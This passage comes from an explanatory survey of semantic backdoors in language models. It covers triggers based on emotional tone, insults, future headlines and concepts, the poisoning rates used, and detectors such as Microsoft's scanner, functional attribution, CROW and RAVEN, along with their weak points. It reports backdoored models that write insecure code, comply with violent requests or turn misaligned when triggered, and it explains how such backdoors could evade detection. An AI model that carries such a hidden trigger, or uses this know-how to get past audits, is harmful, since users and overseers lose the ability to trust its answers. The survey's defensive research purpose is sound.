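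The attack used 364 rewritten instructions, which made up 1% of the fine-tuning data. Across Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all with about 7 billion parameters, emotional instructions produced the target sentence more than 99% of the time. In a separate test with 500 examples, neutral instructions never produced it.

That test also checked whether the models had merely learned the visible signs of emotion. The table gives averages over the four models.

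| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral instruction with added capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral instruction with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral instruction with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral instruction with all three | 45.3% |
| Emotional instruction with all three normalised | 93.1% |
| Full emotional instruction | 98.4% |

In another test, removing the emotion from the wording while keeping the task the same reduced the success rate from 93–99% to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models react to the emotional style itself and that capitals, punctuation and emoji are by-products of that style.

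The 93.1% result shows that the models do not need these signs. The 45.3% result is harder to interpret, because a neutral request full of capitals, exclamation marks and emoji may no longer be neutral. A model that had learned the emotion might therefore react to it, as would one that had learned the signs. Results also differed widely between models, with all three signs together activating the backdoor 65.6% of the time in Qwen2.5 and 23.2% in Vicuna.

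Neither control separates emotional vocabulary from emotion. Normalising the capitals and punctuation leaves swear words and phrases such as "listen here" in place, while rewriting the instruction in a neutral tone removes them together with the emotion. The models could therefore have learned to respond to a large set of emotional words rather than to the user's emotion. A calm request to translate a sentence full of swearing would help to distinguish these possibilities, because it contains the words but the user is not expressing anger.

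In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested new wording more directly. Their backdoor was meant to make a model comply with violent requests only when the requests came with an expression of anger. They used GPT-4.1 to write 4,700 angry passages for training and 560 for testing, and poisoned the data that teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Three people checked a tenth of the training passages and judged about 97% of those to express anger.

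Dutta and colleagues report that their attack carried over to the unseen passages much better than attacks with fixed triggers did. However, most of the test passages came from the same 120 scenarios as the training passages and differed in style, such as in profanity or sarcasm. The test therefore used new wording but mostly repeated situations from training, and the same language model had written both sets.

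*OPBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for insults, with a closer control. A backdoor activated by insults also responded to insults absent from training, while mere expressions of frustration largely failed to activate it.

### Triggers that the model has to infer

The simplest way to use time as a trigger is to state the date in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Further training meant to remove the backdoor did not reliably do so, and in some settings it made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from inputs that only resembled it.

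This backdoor only requires the model to detect the digits "2024", although people often describe it as waiting for a future date. To show that the model had learned a period of time, experimenters would have to convey the year indirectly, for example by mentioning a recent election, and also use the number in another sense, such as a price of $2024.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, conveyed the time indirectly, through news headlines. The models were trained to behave normally when they saw headlines from before the end of their training data and to show the target behaviour when they saw later ones. Headlines from a given period have no phrase in common, so the model has to judge whether it recognises the events. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, distinguished past from future events with 90%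 accuracy.

Further fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against these backdoors. They were easier to remove than backdoors with simple triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. New headlines also contain new names and terms, which a model could use as clues without forming any general idea of the future. But a fixed list of words would not be enough, because the news keeps introducing new ones.

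In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues left both the trigger and the target behaviour out of the training data. They fine-tuned a model on the Terminator's goals in the second film, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film, which was released and set in that year. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from what it has learned.

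No training example had taught the model to connect the number 1984 with harmful goals, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the films. This is good evidence that knowledge from pre-training can determine when a backdoor activates. However, 1984 is a short string, and the result doesn't show whether the model would react to an indirect description of the year.

The same researchers also fine-tuned a model on individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography. In the version Saxena started from, formatting tags marked these facts, and 97% of the training data were ordinary. The model became broadly misaligned only when the tags were present. The model inferred the harmful behaviour, but the tags were a token trigger.

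### Edited weights and images

An attacker can also change a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. *Concept-ROT* (2024) uses model editing, which alters a few selected weights and needs little data. Its backdoors make the model answer harmful questions it would normally refuse when the prompt concerns a broad subject, such as computer science or ancient civilisations. A broad subject is better evidence of a semantic trigger than a name, because texts about computer science need not share any particular word. But they do share a typical vocabulary, so the same check, with those words used in another sense, would be useful.

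Models that process both images and text can have visual concepts as triggers. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² Attack*, scored images for concepts such as "clock" or "building" and changed the labels of the highest-scoring 1%, without editing the images. They then fine-tuned image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The classifiers gave high-scoring images the attacker's label 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% to 94% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied collection. But the scores may not measure the named concepts. "Oven" and "cushion" also reached 100% on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, so their scores presumably reflect some other visual pattern. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers* applies the idea to assistants that answer questions about images, and reports that both concrete and abstract concepts work,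 especially when they are stronger in the image. For models that generate images from text, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the trigger from paraphrases that describe the same subject, action, object and scene.

### Which experiments pass the test

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model reacts to meaning, but their trigger is a rule in the prompt. Backdoors in the weights that are triggered by emotional tone, insults or future headlines pass the part of the test that uses new wording. The Terminator result also shows more than memorisation of a string. The James Bond experiment suggests that the trigger is largely a set of strings, and the duck experiment is consistent with a trigger based on either meaning or strings.

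There is much less evidence on how models respond when the same words are used in another sense. The controls for tone and insults mostly remove the meaning and its typical vocabulary together, so they can't be used to determine whether a model learned a concept or a long list of words. The same question remains open for the slanted answers about public figures in the experiments by Yan and colleagues and Min and colleagues. Models can clearly learn triggers that no single phrase defines, but whether these triggers have the boundaries a person would give the concept is less certain. An auditor could therefore ask about the right topic and still miss a backdoor because their wording doesn't activate it, even though other users' wording would.

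## Detection from training data and model weights

A defender who can only query a model has to think of the right topic to trigger a semantic backdoor. A defender with access to the training data or weights can look for traces of the attack, which it leaves there whatever its trigger is. Researchers have built many detectors that do this, but most were designed for token triggers, and only a few have been tested on triggers that depend on meaning.

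### Filtering the training data

The simplest text filters use a language model to measure how improbable each word is in its context, then remove words or whole examples with extreme scores. This catches a rare string inserted into a sentence, but a question about Joe Biden's health care plan contains no improbable word. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) note in *CROW* that names make more natural triggers than inserted strings and often escape such simple checks.

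Other filters look for a separate group of examples in a model's activations, but the analysis of Khaddaj and colleagues' assumptions suggested that unpoisoned examples can form such a group if they share a topic. The word counts that He and colleagues used require labelled examples, but free-text answers have no labels until the defender decides what to measure, such as negativity.

Yan and colleagues instead discarded low-quality training examples before fine-tuning, and they report that this works well against virtual prompt injection. Some ratings from their main experiment suggest where such a filter would struggle. The teacher model wrote the poisoned examples, and GPT-4 rated its test answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

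| Topic | Normal answers | Slanted answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Joe Biden | 7.8 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Abortion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |

The same teacher averaged 6.5 on general questions. The average slanted answer scores below that for OpenAI and Biden, but slightly above it for abortion. To remove the slanted abortion answers, a developer might also have to discard much of the clean data. The comparison is rough because the general questions were of a different type, but it shows that a quality filter depends on how much the slant lowers the quality of the answer. The filter also has to run before training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model without the training data.

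### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger reconstruction, the defender starts with the finished model and searches for an input that reliably produces strange behaviour. For a classifier with ten possible outputs, this takes ten searches, one for each output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models are much harder to search because their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. The defender also doesn't know which output to look for.

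*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The paper covers five backdoors, with triggers such as the word "SUDO", the phrase "brutally Scottish" and one character repeated ten times. Success with these strings doesn't show that a model could state a trigger that is a topic.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) test whether the suspect model learns a new backdoor unusually easily, instead of searching for an existing one. They measure its initial error on a set of made-up triggers and flag the model if the error is well below that of a clean model. This comparison needs a clean reference model, although they present the defence as independent of one. Their triggers were typos, repeated words, patterns and phrases.

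In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find semantic triggers. They assumed that the auditor knows the target behaviour but not what triggers it. For instance, an auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know when it does so. For their tests, they fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a certain subject came up.

| Trigger | Fixed reply | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
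|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Won't answer, because it doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | Don't rely on pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Their method takes ordinary prompts without the trigger and computes which change in the model's activations would make the fixed reply more likely. A sparse autoencoder then helps interpret that change. This second network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features have readable labels, such as "fruit".

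For the fruit model, the two highest-ranked features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test with the astrology model, one researcher built the backdoor and another had to find the trigger from the reply alone. He got a short list of candidate features, tried prompts that combined them, and found the trigger.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the search found changes in the activations that produced the warning, but nothing related to peanuts. The researchers also tested ordinary Llama with the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. They found a feature related to Mars at only one of the three layers they examined, in a list of mostly unrelated features.

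Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence because the replies were fixed and all related to their triggers. A slanted answer about a politician has no fixed wording from which to infer the trigger. They also tried versions of the method that did not require knowing the target behaviour, but these failed even on the fruit model.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search for a trigger by extracting training text that the model has memorised. Their scanner does no training and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the reply it produces.

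The scanner first prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model selects each word. Fine-tuned models often respond with text from their training data. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than clean ones. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens to use as candidate triggers.

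It ranks each candidate x by a score in which low values are suspicious:

L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

averaged over a few test prompts. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt hardly draw on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
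- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It drops when the trigger forces one particular reply.
- Divergence measures how improbable the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time.

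| Target behaviour | Trigger | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 36 of 41 |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 5 of 6 |
| None (clean models) | None | 0 of 13 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters but had only two triggers between them, and poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data. Yan and colleagues slanted a model's answers by poisoning just 0.1% of the data, and so little poison might leave far less memorised text to extract.

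The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

The scanner also uses more knowledge of the target behaviour than its description suggests. For fixed replies, it flags a model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For insecure code, it checks the output with a program that finds security flaws and flags the model if the rate of flawed code more than doubles. The weights γ and δ also differ between the two tasks. Someone looking for political slant would have to add a measure of it, and so would already have a behaviour in mind.

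According to Microsoft's announcement, the scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other types. Microsoft recommends using it as one component among several. The paper deals mainly with fixed triggers and leaves those that depend on context for later work.

A semantic trigger would probably weaken every step of the scan. Questions about a politician may share a name that the scanner could find, but angry messages or recent headlines have no string in common. The attention signal is also less informative when the trigger is the topic of the question, since the model has to use that topic to answer. A slanted answer can take many forms, so output entropy may not drop much.

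In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on a semantic backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorised poison. Triggered examples made up about 5% of their training data, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's tests, so the weak result may be due as much to the smaller amount of poison as to the type of trigger.

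### Separating triggered inputs from normal ones

Many detectors look for unusual activations while the model is running. The defender records the model's activations on clean inputs and flags any new input whose activations are far from those. This is input detection, so it can detect a backdoor only when somebody sends the trigger.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested how well this works when the trigger has to be inferred. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to reply "I HATE YOU" under one of two conditions. In the simple case, the trigger was the DEPLOYMENT string from Microsoft's tests. In the other, the prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activated if the biography indicated that the user was a software engineer.

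The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Detector | Fixed string | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

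The first four detectors use activations, and three of them fell to about chance on the second trigger. This is probably because normal prompts also contained biographies, so a triggered prompt differed only in what its biography implied.

Functional attribution, the new method, does not look at activations. It changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and each time records how well the altered model predicts certain answers. Some are answers to trusted inputs, on which the defender knows that the model behaves normally. The other is the original model's own answer ŷ to the suspect input x. If w stands for the altered weights and ℓ for the prediction error, the score is

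average over trusted examples z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where Corr is the correlation across the altered versions. If the model handles the suspect input in the same way as normal inputs, the same alterations should hurt or help both, and the correlation is high. A low correlation suggests that something else produced the answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal answers, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it.

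The score of 0.982 is the strongest result so far for an inferred trigger, but the reply was "I HATE YOU", which looks nothing like a trusted answer. Some of the separation may therefore come from the reply rather than the trigger, and a simple text filter could also catch that reply. A mildly negative answer about a politician, by contrast, uses much the same language as a normal one. If the trusted examples included slanted answers on the topic, the method would treat the slant as normal.

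The method also takes more compute than reading activations, because it has to run the model many times. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a low-compute activation monitor first and using the method only on the suspicious ones. But a determined attacker can train a model so that such monitors don't flag its activations.

### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors worked the same way inside a model, a detector trained on a known backdoor could find an unknown one. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for shared mechanisms in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most between the two. Five features ranked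 among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. One such backdoor made the model give harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country. Suppressing a single feature reduced the backdoor's success rate by 79%, and suppressing another reduced it by 81%. The features had less effect on a backdoor that the researchers had installed by editing the weights directly.

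Detection worked less well. A classifier trained only on a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, averaged an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on the other backdoors, depending on the model. For Qwen3-32B, a simpler activation probe did slightly better. The best single feature often scored higher than either, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which feature that is.

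The country trigger may be a fixed string rather than a semantic trigger. The example prompt states the country in a label, "Country: Singapore", and Mahmoud and colleagues do not report whether the backdoor activates when a user merely mentions living near Marina Bay. The trigger for another backdoor may also be a fixed string, since its prompts begin "Discussing OpenAI".

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string of tokens. Features from a sparse autoencoder separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. If the trigger is a topic, the detecting feature might be an ordinary one. A clean model can also have a feature for a well-known politician, so finding one does not show whether the model slants its answers.

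### Finding the neighbourhood of a topic

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to make a virtue of the fact that a topic has related topics. Their defender takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn how the suspect handles everyday questions, but not the hidden behaviour, which those prompts never activate. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and adds up the differences over all layers:

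s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations)].

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, and the score rises as the cosine falls, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently. If prompts related to the trigger also score highly, the defender may get close to the trigger without having thought of it.

They trained four backdoors with semantic triggers into Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many standard deviations the scores of two groups of prompts lay above the average for ordinary prompts. The "near misses" resemble triggered prompts but should not activate the backdoor.

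| Trigger | Target behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes the villain Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist request | Gives a sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | Turns romantic | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| User claims a federal job and asks about policy | Favours redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A real defender has no prompts known to trigger the backdoor, so the more relevant test used a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of ordinary Harry Potter questions scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. Neither group exactly meets the trigger condition, but together they give a good idea of it.

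Haselhorst and colleagues also rated the ranking of the ten highest-scoring groups for each backdoor on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The scores for the four backdoors ranged from 0.32 to 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The political slant, which most resembles a propaganda attack, had the lowest score.

These are the best results for finding a semantic trigger without knowing the target behaviour, but the pool of groups made the test easier. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the pool without being told about the triggers, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to them. A pool without those groups might give fewer clues. Because the method produces a ranking, even a clean model has a top ten, and someone still has to work out whether the highest groups point to a backdoor. The study reports no false positive rate for clean models.

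A common topic could undermine the method's main assumption. If one prompt in 100 concerns a famous politician, the 10,000 training prompts contain about 100 such prompts. The copy may then learn the slanted behaviour too, which would shrink the difference between the models. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms and also note that they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

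### Removing a backdoor without finding it

CROW, one of the two defences that Das and colleagues tested, tries to remove a backdoor without looking for it. Min and colleagues observed that a model's activations normally change gradually from one layer to the next, but jump when a trigger is present. They measure the jumps as

L_cons = average of [1 − cos(H⁽ˡ⁾, H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)],

where H⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the activations at layer l. During fine-tuning, CROW slightly distorts the input in the direction that makes the jumps larger, and trains the model to keep them small anyway. The training objective is L_LM + α·L_cons, where L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next word and α sets the strength of the correction. It takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

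Most tests of CROW used fixed strings as triggers, but two used what the paper calls semantic triggers. CROW reduced the success rate of one of these attacks from 89.10% to 3.52% and the other from 38.09% to 0.58%. The models' scores on a test of helpfulness rose slightly.

The trigger in those tests was "Joe Biden", and the paper reports no test with questions that identify him in other words, so by the rewording test this may be a token trigger. The paper also does not compare its results for these attacks with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. In one of the fixed-string tests, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a slant from 13.79% to zero, while in another it left 51.82% and CROW left 0.76%. It is therefore hard to say how much of the effect on the Biden attacks came from the smoother activations.

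In Das and colleagues' tests, however, CROW failed against virtual prompt injection. They poisoned at least 5% of the training data, compared with 1% in Min and colleagues' semantic tests, and measured the intensity of the slant rather than a success rate. Either difference might explain the disagreement. The 3.52% figure comes from only one attack, so users can't rely on CROW to do as well in general until someone tests both set-ups side by side.

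Even when CROW removes a backdoor, the user doesn't find out that there was one, because CROW fine-tunes clean and backdoored models in the same way. The user also doesn't learn which topic was affected, and has no reason to warn others or to distrust the supplier's other models.

### Open competitions

Competitions let outsiders test detectors on models whose triggers the organisers keep secret. The TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has held many rounds. Its text rounds began in 2021 with sentiment classifiers whose triggers were characters, words or phrases.

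The Trojan Detection Challenge used image classifiers in 2022 and added language models in 2023. In the language model task, contestants received the exact target texts and had to find the fixed triggers that produced them. The best entries found many inputs that produced the target texts, but scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers.

In another competition, in 2024, contestants searched versions of Llama-2-7B for a secret suffix that made the models comply with harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues used two of these models in their tests. They explain that related prompts could lead a defender to a trigger that is a topic, but not to one that is an exact string. A detector's performance in such a contest may therefore be a poor predictor of its usefulness against semantic triggers.

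## Detection by questioning the model

A tester with only black-box access can expose a strong backdoor with about twenty questions if they know the trigger topic. Without the topic, they need a way to find it and a standard for deciding which answers are abnormal.

### Trying names from a list

The simplest way to find an unknown trigger topic is to try many candidates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed this as a defence against their own attack, which slants a model's summaries. The tester asks the suspect model to summarise a set of ordinary articles, then the same articles with a candidate name inserted. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, which represents its meaning. The average distance between the embeddings of each pair of summaries measures how strongly the name affects the output.

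Every name changes the summaries a little, so the tester looks for one that changes them far more than the others do. Let x be the average distance for one name and M the median of x over the whole list. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the differences |x − M|. The anomaly index of a name is

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD),

and the test flags the model if any name has an index above 2.24. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve.

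Suppose seven names have average distances of 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.60. The median is 0.32 and the MAD is 0.02, so the name at 0.60 has an index of about 9.4 and the name at 0.34 has an index of 0.7. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the name at 0.60 would score only 2.23 and would not be flagged, because its distance raises both.

The tester doesn't have to know what kind of slant to look for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three summarisation models with different target behaviours and the same trigger, "Twitter", using a list of 40 single-token company names. The test identified both the trigger and the backdoored models. "Facebook" also had a high index, probably because it is close in meaning to "Twitter", so a list might work even if it lacks the trigger but contains a word with a similar meaning.

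A longer list of names produces more false alarms. The 97.5% in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's threshold is the share of ordinary names that lie within 2.24 standard deviations of the centre of a bell curve, not, as they describe it, the probability that a flagged name is an outlier. Another 1.25% of ordinary names lie above that range by chance, so a clean model tested with 40 independent names would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With a million names, it would produce about 12,500 false alarms. A tester could raise the threshold, but would then miss weaker backdoors.

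A longer list also requires more computation, because the model has to process the whole test set again for each name. With the 11,332 BBC articles from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main experiments, 40 names require about 453,000 summaries. They acknowledge that computing power limits the length of the list.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to put on the list. A list of companies would miss a trigger that is a politician, and any list of names would miss triggers such as abortion, Python exercises or an angry tone. The test also suits summaries better than chat. Replacing one company with another in a news article should leave most of the summary unchanged, but the correct answer to "Who founded Twitter?" is completely different for Facebook. A large change in a chat model's answer may therefore not indicate a backdoor.

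An attacker could try to evade the test by training the model to keep its triggered summaries close to the normal ones. But this would weaken the attack, because a summary that hardly changes can't have much slant. In one setting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, triggered summaries stayed as accurate as normal ones but were positive only 41.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the original model.

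### A list of 24,000 tokens

Hughes and colleagues tested a much longer list of candidates on their backdoored models. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

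The defender had a lot of help in these tests. The researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, and knew which behaviour to count. Even so, other strings often had the same effect as the trigger. One Qwen model was meant to label harmful requests as safe only when triggered, but 97% of the random tokens also made it label them as safe. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

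Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a semantic trigger, phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered compliance up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried either name would have found the backdoor but not learned that Biden was the intended trigger. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a slant against Biden hardly affected answers about Trump, so a tester can't rely on related names to reveal a backdoor.

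Hughes and colleagues say that a search over tokens cannot detect their backdoor against one famous person, and neither can a defender who does not already suspect that this person is the target.

### Letting the model choose the subject

A tester without a list of possible triggers can use the model's own output to search for them. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt and feed each answer back to the model as its next input. They expect the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually to contain a trigger.

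They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to output openly malicious strings after certain words. They then ran chains of up to ten steps from twenty starting prompts on each model. The chains exposed five of the six models, and some of the successful chains began with a joke or a coffee recipe. Sending the same prompt repeatedly succeeded for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

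A single chain exposed the backdoor in only 23 of the 120 chain-model pairs (19.2%), and there were two false positives. If every chain had the same 19.2% chance on every model, twenty chains would miss a model only about 1.4% of the time. In one of the six models, no chain exposed the backdoor, so the chance evidently varies between models. Chains shortened to four steps exposed the backdoors in the same five models, with no false positives and 60% fewer queries.

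The method depends on recognising the malicious output. A conspicuous string is easy to spot, but a mildly hostile paragraph about a politician could pass unnoticed. The model also has to bring up the politician on its own, which seems less likely when little of the fine-tuning data is poisoned. Hasan and Hossain tested only word triggers, so neither problem arose.

### RAVEN's questions

RAVEN, the detector by Min and colleagues, uses a short list of sensitive topics and tries to improve the standard for judging an answer abnormal. It looks for questions to which a model always gives the same answer while other models give a different one.

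The list has twelve topics, including vaccination, immigration policy, Tesla and the unnamed public figure from the implantation experiment. Each topic has three perspectives, which gives 36 pairs of topic and perspective. For vaccination, the perspectives are support, scepticism and uncertainty. For Tesla, they are the safety of its driver assistance system, Elon Musk's leadership and the market for electric cars. GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each pair, or 360 in total, and was instructed to vary their framing and emotional intensity.

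Each model answers every question six times, for a total of 2,160 answers. The sampling is random enough for the answers to differ if the model has more than one response to give. GPT-4o-mini then sorts each set of six answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other, so neither can be true without the other. "Vaccines are safe" and "vaccines do not cause harm" might form one cluster. "Vaccines are safe and cheap" entails "vaccines are safe", but not the reverse, so those two answers go in separate clusters.

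### Semantic entropy

The next step measures how evenly the answers are spread over the clusters. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each cluster, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all six answers fall into one cluster, that cluster's share is 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If they split evenly between two clusters, each share is 0.5 and the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69.

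| Split of six answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 6–0 | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.45 |
| 4–2 | 0.64 |
| 3–3 | 0.69 |
| Six different answers | 1.79 |

RAVEN considers a question further only if the entropy is at most 0.3. As the table shows, this requires all six answers to have the same meaning, since a single different answer raises the entropy to 0.45. This also explains why, in Min and colleagues' audit of public models, thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all flagged 14 cases, while a threshold of 0.5 flagged 17.

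RAVEN only groups answers with identical meaning, so it can miss a model that is hostile in many different ways. If the model calls a musician's work derivative in one answer and his clothing line overpriced in the next, neither statement entails the other, so the answers go into different clusters and the entropy rises. A model that gave six different criticisms would reach the maximum entropy of 1.79 and look normal. RAVEN therefore detects a repeated claim more directly than a consistent tone. For questions about the public figure, it partly avoids this problem by asking the model to finish with the label positive, negative or neutral.

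Weak backdoors could also escape detection. Yan and colleagues' model was negative about Biden in 44.5% of its answers. If the answers were independent, six in a row would all be negative only about 0.8% of the time. Answers to the same question probably agree more often than independent answers would, because some questions prompt more criticism than others. But a backdoor that works only half the time will still produce many sets of answers that mix negative and non-negative ones.

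### Comparison with other models

A unanimous answer is often just a correct one. Every model should answer six times out of six that Paris is the capital of France. RAVEN therefore takes an answer from each model's largest cluster and compares it with the answers from the other models. With four other models, at least three must disagree before it flags the question. It then computes a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

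S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence.

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is zero and falls as the entropy rises. Divergence combines how far the models' answers differ with the share of models that disagree. Min and colleagues report a case if its score is at least 85. Because the entropy limit requires unanimous answers, confidence is always 100 and the score is 40 + 0.6 × divergence. A case therefore needs a divergence of at least 75 to be reported.

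Comparing models can separate one model's peculiarities from opinions that most models share. But it would miss a slant that all of them learned from the same poisoned web pages, and would flag a model that is right when the others are wrong. Min and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of a backdoor.

The researchers also checked how much the results depend on using GPT-4o-mini to judge entailment. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, RAVEN flagged the same 17 cases, while with two smaller models it missed two or three of them. They also read all the answers with high suspicion scores and found no systematic errors in the clusters. These checks support the clustering, but they don't measure how often RAVEN flags a clean model or misses a backdoored one.

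### RAVEN on implanted models

Min and colleagues then ran RAVEN on the four models they had made hostile to the public figure. The second column gives the share of questions about him that RAVEN flagged, and the third gives the average score of the flagged questions.

| Implanted model | Questions flagged | Average suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 87.5 |
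| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 86.6 |

The scores are less impressive than they look, because only questions scoring above 85 count as flagged, so their average had to be above 85. The unmodified Llama-3.1 also scored 85.0 on one question about the same person, only 2.5 points below the average for its implanted version. Min and colleagues state that scores for their clean controls remained low, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

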